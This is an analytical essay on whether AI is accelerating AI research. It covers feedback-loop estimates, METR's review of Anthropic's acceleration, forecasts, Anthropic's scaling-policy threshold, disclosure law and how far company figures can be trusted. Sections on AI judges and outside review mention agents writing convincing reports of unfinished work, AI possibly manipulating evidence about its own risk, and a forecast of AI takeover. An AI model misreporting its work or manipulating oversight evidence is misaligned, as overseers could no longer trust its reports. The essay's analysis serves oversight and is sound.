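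The number of chips a company has won't stay fixed either, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute. This loop is slower than the one in software because it depends on factories, power supplies and planning permission. Opponents of data centres stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Training a large model can also take months, and the model's discoveries can't fully feed back into AI development until a successor has finished training. More efficient algorithms shorten a run of fixed size, but a company that uses its gains this way gives up some of the improvement a longer run could have brought. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in 2026, the forecast probability of very fast take-offs fell.

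### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop is already self-sustaining. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the number of points gained when algorithms improve.

The paper sets the first number at 1. It estimates the third from data on how scores rise with training compute, which imply that efficiency has to grow by about 15% to add one point (strictly, 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold improvement). So each added point has to make research at least 15% more productive for effort to keep up with the difficulty of the next improvement.

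The actual figure appears to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, as the company's staff poll suggested, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues regard the 4x figure as very likely too high, and it covers only labour, so 9% is a high estimate. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period but appears to be getting stronger.

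The result is sensitive to the first number. If r is 2.1, based on the estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, the product rises from about 0.6 to 1.2, which is above the threshold. But these inputs are inconsistent. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training compute grew four- to fivefold, the index would rise by about 25 points a year, whereas the AI Futures Project puts the actual rate at 15. Lowering the third number to match the observed rate reduces the product to about 0.75, which is still below the threshold, though by a smaller margin than before.

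Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate the missing number. According to a 2023 comparison of training and inference, one extra index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the effect on total research effort. For that effect to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half. No company has published its share, but it is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had increased 100-fold in six months.

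This calibration can be updated with METR's later assessment. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, on a scale that seems roughly comparable to Epoch AI's. If Cotra is right that researchers now get a 10x uplift, and all of it arose within the last year, each point added about 8%. If the uplift was still 2x in the second quarter of 2026 and reached 10x by October, each point added about 13%. Both estimates are below 15% and neither accounts for the need for compute, but the second is close enough that small errors in the inputs could reverse the answer. The 10x figure is also inferred from the faster progress, so it would be lower if AI caused less of that progress than METR thinks.

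Davidson draws a similar lesson. More capable AI systems seem to add much more research labour than Davidson had expected, but the evidence that labour can substitute for compute is only slightly stronger than before. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way".

### METR saw no clear bottleneck

METR reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next twelve months. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. Davidson notes that METR was not confident about this and that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so readers can't check which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out.

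I would still give some weight to METR's finding of no obstacle to further acceleration, because METR had seen internal data and forecasts that no other outsider has. But it is mainly evidence about the near future, since a bottleneck often shows up only when everything around it has become faster, as code review did at Anthropic. Even without an obstacle, further acceleration might still depend on new chips and staff, which Anthropic will presumably keep adding.

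Two of the nine economists reach a compatible view from theory in a METR note. They list shortages of data, training compute, inference and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", and they call their own calibration very loose.

### What the projections assume

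In the most dramatic projection, Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation from METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that better models will keep speeding up researchers, and that their gains will grow faster than research gets harder. The second assumption is demanding, because in the worked example based on Cotra's account, uplift had to grow about fourfold a year just to hold progress at twice the old pace. The uplift staff reported rose from 4x in March 2026 to 12x in November, or about fivefold a year. On those numbers, the pace of progress would still be rising, but not by much.

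The AI Futures Project used a simpler method in its second-quarter update for 2026 to forecast when AI could replace a leading company's human programmers, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding uplift of 2x, a final uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one therefore has to go from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

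The wait depends most on the doubling time. It is 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, whereas raising the final uplift from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The estimate of the doubling time relies largely on two surveys of Anthropic staff that aren't really comparable. The first gave a median of 1.25x among people selected from the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second, seven months later, gave an average of 4x among research staff. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo's group corrected this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly to take account of other researchers' impressions. *My picture of the present in AI* provides some independent support. In it, Greenblatt estimates that the speed-up in research engineering was 1.4x at the start of 2026 and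 1.6x shortly before the Mythos announcement. If that increase took about three months, the doubling time is also about five months.

METR's result led the group to replace this forecast within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

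| What the method extends into the future | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent improvement in research taste, as a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift from each index point, as a rising line | July or December 2027 |
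| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The first three methods do not assume that automation will speed up progress any further, so they would give similar dates even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. Agreement between the methods is less reassuring because they draw on overlapping evidence from one company over about a year. The full model also gives later dates if its runs have to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026.

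In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its published success rates make this look possible for short tasks. If the odds of success keep improving at the rate seen from March to October 2026, agents will complete about 92% of tasks of two to eight hours by that date. This projection assumes that the improvement came from better models, not from researchers delegating easier work. It also doesn't cover choosing what to research, which few of those tasks involve.

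Anthropic describes three scenarios, without dates or probabilities. In the first, progress stalls because judgment doesn't improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set directions, and efficiency gains compound. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and the supply of compute determines the pace of progress.

Anthropic expects the second scenario and considers a stall unlikely, because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off so far. This is weak evidence, since a curve can look exponential until shortly before it flattens. The second scenario also doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, because gains can keep adding up even if each one is smaller than the last.

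### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have missed in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described arguments for very fast progress that year that had seemed reasonably compelling. If they had been right, models might have completed eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Instead, METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress was about 50% faster than before, without any very large jump.

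Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up for 2026 was probably too low, but METR's estimate of about 2x is too uncertain to show by how much.

The AI Futures Project has had a similar experience. In its second-quarter update, it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published in 2025. In November it calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario. Under its most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of such a large speed-up by then was less than 4%.

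In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction in many fields, gave 8%. If Anthropic's index is a fair guide, the growth rate at Anthropic has already doubled with more than two years to go, but this is one company's first year at that pace, and the pace may not last.

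Many people have shortened their forecasts since METR's report. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but that many sceptics remain. The revised forecasts are mostly responses to the same METR report, so the number of people revising adds little to the evidence in that report.

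### Measured, estimated and assumed

These projections draw on direct measurements of past progress, but they still rely on assumptions about the factors that determine whether growth will sustain itself.

| Input | Status | Value or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's capability scores | Measured | 1.9x the earlier pace, mostly on the company's own benchmarks |
| Index points gained from more training compute | Measured | 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase |
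| Efficiency of image recognition | Measured | Doubled about every 9 months, 2012–2022 |
| Progress in algorithms for language models | Estimated | 1.5x to 10x a year |
| Growth of research staff | Estimated | 2x to 3x a year |
| Researcher uplift | Estimated | About 2x in spring 2026, perhaps 10x by October |
| Returns to research in the past | Estimated | 0.4 to 4, depending on field and method |
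| Returns to research once AI does all the work | Assumed | Past values, adjusted by judgment |
| How well labour can replace experiment compute | Assumed | Attempts to estimate it were inconclusive |
| First doubling time after full automation | Assumed | 1 month or 12 months in the examples above |
| Continued growth of uplift at its recent rate | Assumed | Extrapolation from about a year of surveys |
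| Distance to the limits of software | Assumed | Rough comparison with human learning |

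## How far can company figures be trusted?

Company figures about AI research are usually reliable as counts, but they can still mislead because each company decides which figures to publish and how to define them. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's public risk report described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

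### Reasons to aim high and reasons to aim low

A company that sells AI wants to show that its models do valuable work, and AI research is among the most valuable work they can do for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-offering document as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A large speed-up suggests to investors that the plan is working. The offering, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). In June, days after an initial filing to go public, Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code. Tom's Hardware noted the timing, and that all of the figures were self-reported and unaudited.

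High figures also support a call for regulation, so someone who sincerely fears AI's growing role in building AI has as much reason to stress them as someone with shares to sell. OpenAI published its September research figures on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) covers both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that same month, and the first concern he named was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

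Companies also have incentives to publish a low figure, or none. A low figure keeps a company under the thresholds in its own safety policy and gives critics less to object to. Publishing details can also help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the company's redactions partly by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

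Because the incentives conflict, it is more useful to adjust a company's figures according to each document's purpose than to discount them all by a fixed percentage. Product announcements and recruitment material will tend to give figures that are too high, and risk reports figures that are too low. A statement deserves extra weight when it runs against the document's purpose, as when Anthropic warned, in a piece about how much Claude does, that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

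### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways, one of which is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The actual or expected rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

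In the policy's example of doubling the pace of progress, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. On Cotra's assumptions, that takes a researcher uplift of about 9x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

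The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before, which gives METR's 1.9x. If the company's best three generations without much AI help had gained 18 points a year, the ratio under the policy would be only 1.6. The wording also leaves room for judgment, with terms such as "expect", "plausible" and "seems likely". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public text in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

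Crossing it commits Anthropic to more work but not to a general halt. The company plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test its models' alignment systematically;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bounty programme;
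- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside review.

Anthropic also promises that, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The policy went further before February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic therefore has less reason than before to stay under the threshold, though outside review and extra security still require money and attention.

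Anthropic also defines the threshold for automated AI research itself. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the policy changes since the previous report, so verdicts from different dates may be based on different tests.

### Two risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

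Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A small sample can be a serious problem by itself. If 17% of a company's staff would answer yes to a question, a random sample of 16 people would include none of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic had also made a small mistake by counting one missing answer as a no.

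METR's more important objection was that the report's argument concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing anyone. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

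The public version of the August report said that acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought the public version would have been more informative if it had put the factor at about 2.

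At 1.97 times the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes a year and about six days, compared with a year at exactly double the old pace. No existing method can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish the two. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor exceeded 2, before allowing for Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high.

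"Less than 2" was therefore defensible, but it concealed how close the company was to 2, since it would have been equally true of a factor of 1.3. If the factor rises by 0.1 a month, a company at 1.3 reaches 2 in seven months, and a company at 1.97 reaches it in about nine days. News coverage could only repeat the vaguer version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

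METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low but criticised how the company had presented the evidence.

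### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic gave a third account of the same threshold in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors before it first sells shares to the public. The statement was filed on 26 October, and the account changed twice in fifteen days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statement's three versions.

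| Date of filing | On the threshold | On noticing an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | No current model designated as exceeding it | Anthropic might notice only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | It had in the past noticed only afterwards |
| 10 November | Anthropic has determined that it has met it | Same as on 2 November |

Anthropic based its November determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's pace.

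Relying on expectations makes sense for a safety policy, because benchmark scores lag behind the research and a company that waited for them would always act late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic would not let it publish. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

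On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Holding back a product costs money, so the pause is better evidence of what the company's leaders believe than any figure in a filing. The pause also makes Anthropic's progress harder for outsiders to measure. If the company keeps using new models internally, its public models will be a less and less reliable guide to how fast it is moving.

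### What the law requires

Statements in a share offering carry legal risks that a blog post mostly doesn't. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important to investors, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For statements made elsewhere, the general rule against securities fraud requires proof of intent or recklessness.

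The same law may help explain why the wording changed so quickly. The federal appeals court that covers California let investors' claims against Alphabet and Facebook proceed because the companies had allegedly described a risk as something that might happen when it already had. A company that knows it has missed an acceleration is therefore safer saying so than warning that it might miss one.

Liability is a weaker check on forecasts. An honest opinion about the future isn't false just because it turns out wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The determination of 10 November is largely an opinion of this kind. Investors can sue only over losses, so the law also does little about a figure that misleads the public without hurting the share price.

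The most relevant disclosure law for AI developers is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, Anthropic took in $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law does not require them to report how much AI speeds up their research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence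 on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. OpenAI's own framework includes AI self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks, so under this proposal a company would have to track its progress towards RSI. Auditors would still need a common definition of that progress, because otherwise one company could report lines of code and another its score on a private index. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence Anthropic has withheld, which he thinks would be quicker.

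### Questions to ask of any figure

Until such rules exist, readers have to do some of the auditing themselves, starting with what a figure counts, because this often changes in the retelling. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Kahn's article opens by calling this more than three days of research output, which turns a measure of effort into one of output. AP (2026) similarly reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

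"Per person" can mean several things too. OpenAI's record was for experiments per active experimenter, which Kahn shortens to experiments per researcher. In a group of 100 researchers, 40 might run five experiments each, for a total of 200. If agents make experiments easier and 60 people then run four each, the total rises to 240. The number of experiments per researcher rises by 20%, while the number per active experimenter falls by 20%.

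A ratio can look dramatic when the baseline is close to zero. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, an increase of at least 26-fold. Over the same period, the share that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter, from about 99% to 74%. The fall of a quarter gives a better idea of how much the researchers' work had changed.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, according to Rijo's figures, so the company could spend more on nearly everything. Any comparison with the year before includes the effects of that money unless someone has adjusted for them.

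The figures a company leaves out are the hardest problem for readers to detect. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of productivity. None has really changed, but chance alone typically moves each one up or down by about 10% a year. The best of the 20 will typically show a gain of about 19%. If the company publishes only that one, the figure will be accurate but will suggest an improvement that didn't happen. The company can prevent this by choosing in advance which measures to publish, or by publishing the same ones every quarter, including those that stop rising.

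### When AI marks the work

Several figures in this field depend on an AI judge, including OpenAI's success rates for its agents and Anthropic's figures for coding sessions and for the share of research that Claude leads. Nobody could read that many transcripts. Applying one standard to every session also makes an AI judge more consistent than busy people with different standards, but it means that the judge's mistakes don't average out.

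Let t be the true success rate, a the chance that the judge passes a real success, and b the chance that it passes a failure. The published rate is then

$$a\,t + b\,(1-t).$$

OpenAI's published success rate for tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If its judge passed 95% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones in both months, the true rates would be 4% and 35%. Both published figures would then be too high, but the true improvement would be larger, at 31 percentage points instead of 23.

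A judge whose error rate changes over time is a bigger problem than one whose error rate stays constant. Agents may learn to write more convincing reports of work they didn't finish. If the true success rate stayed at 20% while the share of failures that the judge passed rose from 5% to 34%, the published rate would rise from 23% to 46%. This is an extreme case, and the growing use of agents at OpenAI makes it unlikely, but the published rates alone don't rule it out.

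People can detect such errors by checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts. In the first example, 28% of the passes in October would be false. A check of 200 passes would measure that share to within about six percentage points, enough to reveal the problem. A company that publishes a rate from an AI judge should repeat the check for each new generation of agents and publish the results beside the rate.

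A judge from the same family as the agent may also have the same weaknesses, so an argument that misled one can mislead the other. AI has also begun to check the evidence on AI risk. The August risk report includes Claude's review of one of the report's risk assessments, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics behind the estimate of researcher uplift but no second person did. Others can easily find errors in published algebra, but in a risk assessment, the system being assessed could benefit from the result. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at the threshold for automated research, AI systems might be able to manipulate much of the key evidence.

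### What an outside reviewer can add

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic's work varied considerably during 2026. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a more limited review, based only on the internal version of the August report.

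| METR's review | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's rights over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of access | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section of the risk report (October) | The internal report | Veto publication or redact | No redactions, no changed conclusions |
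| Acceleration assessment (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic made no redactions where it held a veto, and it removed the most where METR had seen the most. Reviewers with deep access see information that matters to competitors, so a reviewer who sees more evidence may be able to publish less of it. The subject also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from redactions that METR explicitly noted, none of the four companies removed anything important to the conclusions. Companies seem much more willing to share evidence about whether their agents are under control than about what makes their research fast.

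For the acceleration assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose when a redaction mattered. It published a list of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and its team was not unanimous about the doubling.

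Even so, the hidden evidence can't have narrowed METR's estimate of the acceleration very much. The public benchmark analysis gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method, and after seeing all the evidence, METR still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The hidden evidence matters far more for METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted free tokens, and it says it uses the access and tokens companies provide for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A bigger concern is that METR cannot do this kind of work without the companies' permission, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has published criticisms of both risk reports, which suggests it has resisted this pressure so far.

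Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for the next reviews. Once a model crosses the research threshold, any heavily redacted risk report that covers it must go to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons and comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified, but can't publish confidential information. It is somewhat unclear when this requirement takes effect, because it applies to a model that crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic has determined that its overall pace meets the threshold. The plan for outside review at the threshold, however, does not depend on a particular model. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so the next report is due by February 2027.

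### Ten figures graded

In the table, independence refers to who produced the data and who analysed them. The last column gives separate confidence levels for the number itself and for what people usually infer from it when those levels differ.

| Figure | Level of evidence | Independence | Main gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day | Activity | Company's own count | No link to results | High for use, very low for progress |
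| Anthropic merges 8x as much code per person | Output | Company's own count | Value of the extra lines | High for volume, low for productivity |
| OpenAI's serving costs fell by 20% | Output | Company's own measurement | No starting point or dates | Fairly high for the saving, low for AI's share |
| Gemini's training time fell by 1% | Output | Company's own measurement | No figure for later rounds | High |
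| OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks of two to four hours | Output | Company's data, AI judge | Changing mix of tasks | Moderate for the rise, low for the level |
| Developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025 | Task speed | Independent randomised trial | Old models, unusually hard setting | Fairly high for that setting, very low for today |
| People worked 1.8x as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 | Task speed | Independent randomised pilot | One task, nobody without AI | Moderate for that task, low for research |
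| Anthropic's staff report working 12x as fast | Task speed | Staff's own impressions | Emoji votes in informal polls | Low |
| Anthropic's capability scores rise 1.9x as fast as before | Pace of progress | Outside analysis of company data | Private benchmarks, redacted evidence | Fairly high for some acceleration, low for the exact factor |
| Feedback was at most 60% as strong as needed in spring 2026 | Compounding | Outside economists, partly company data | Returns to research poorly known | Low |
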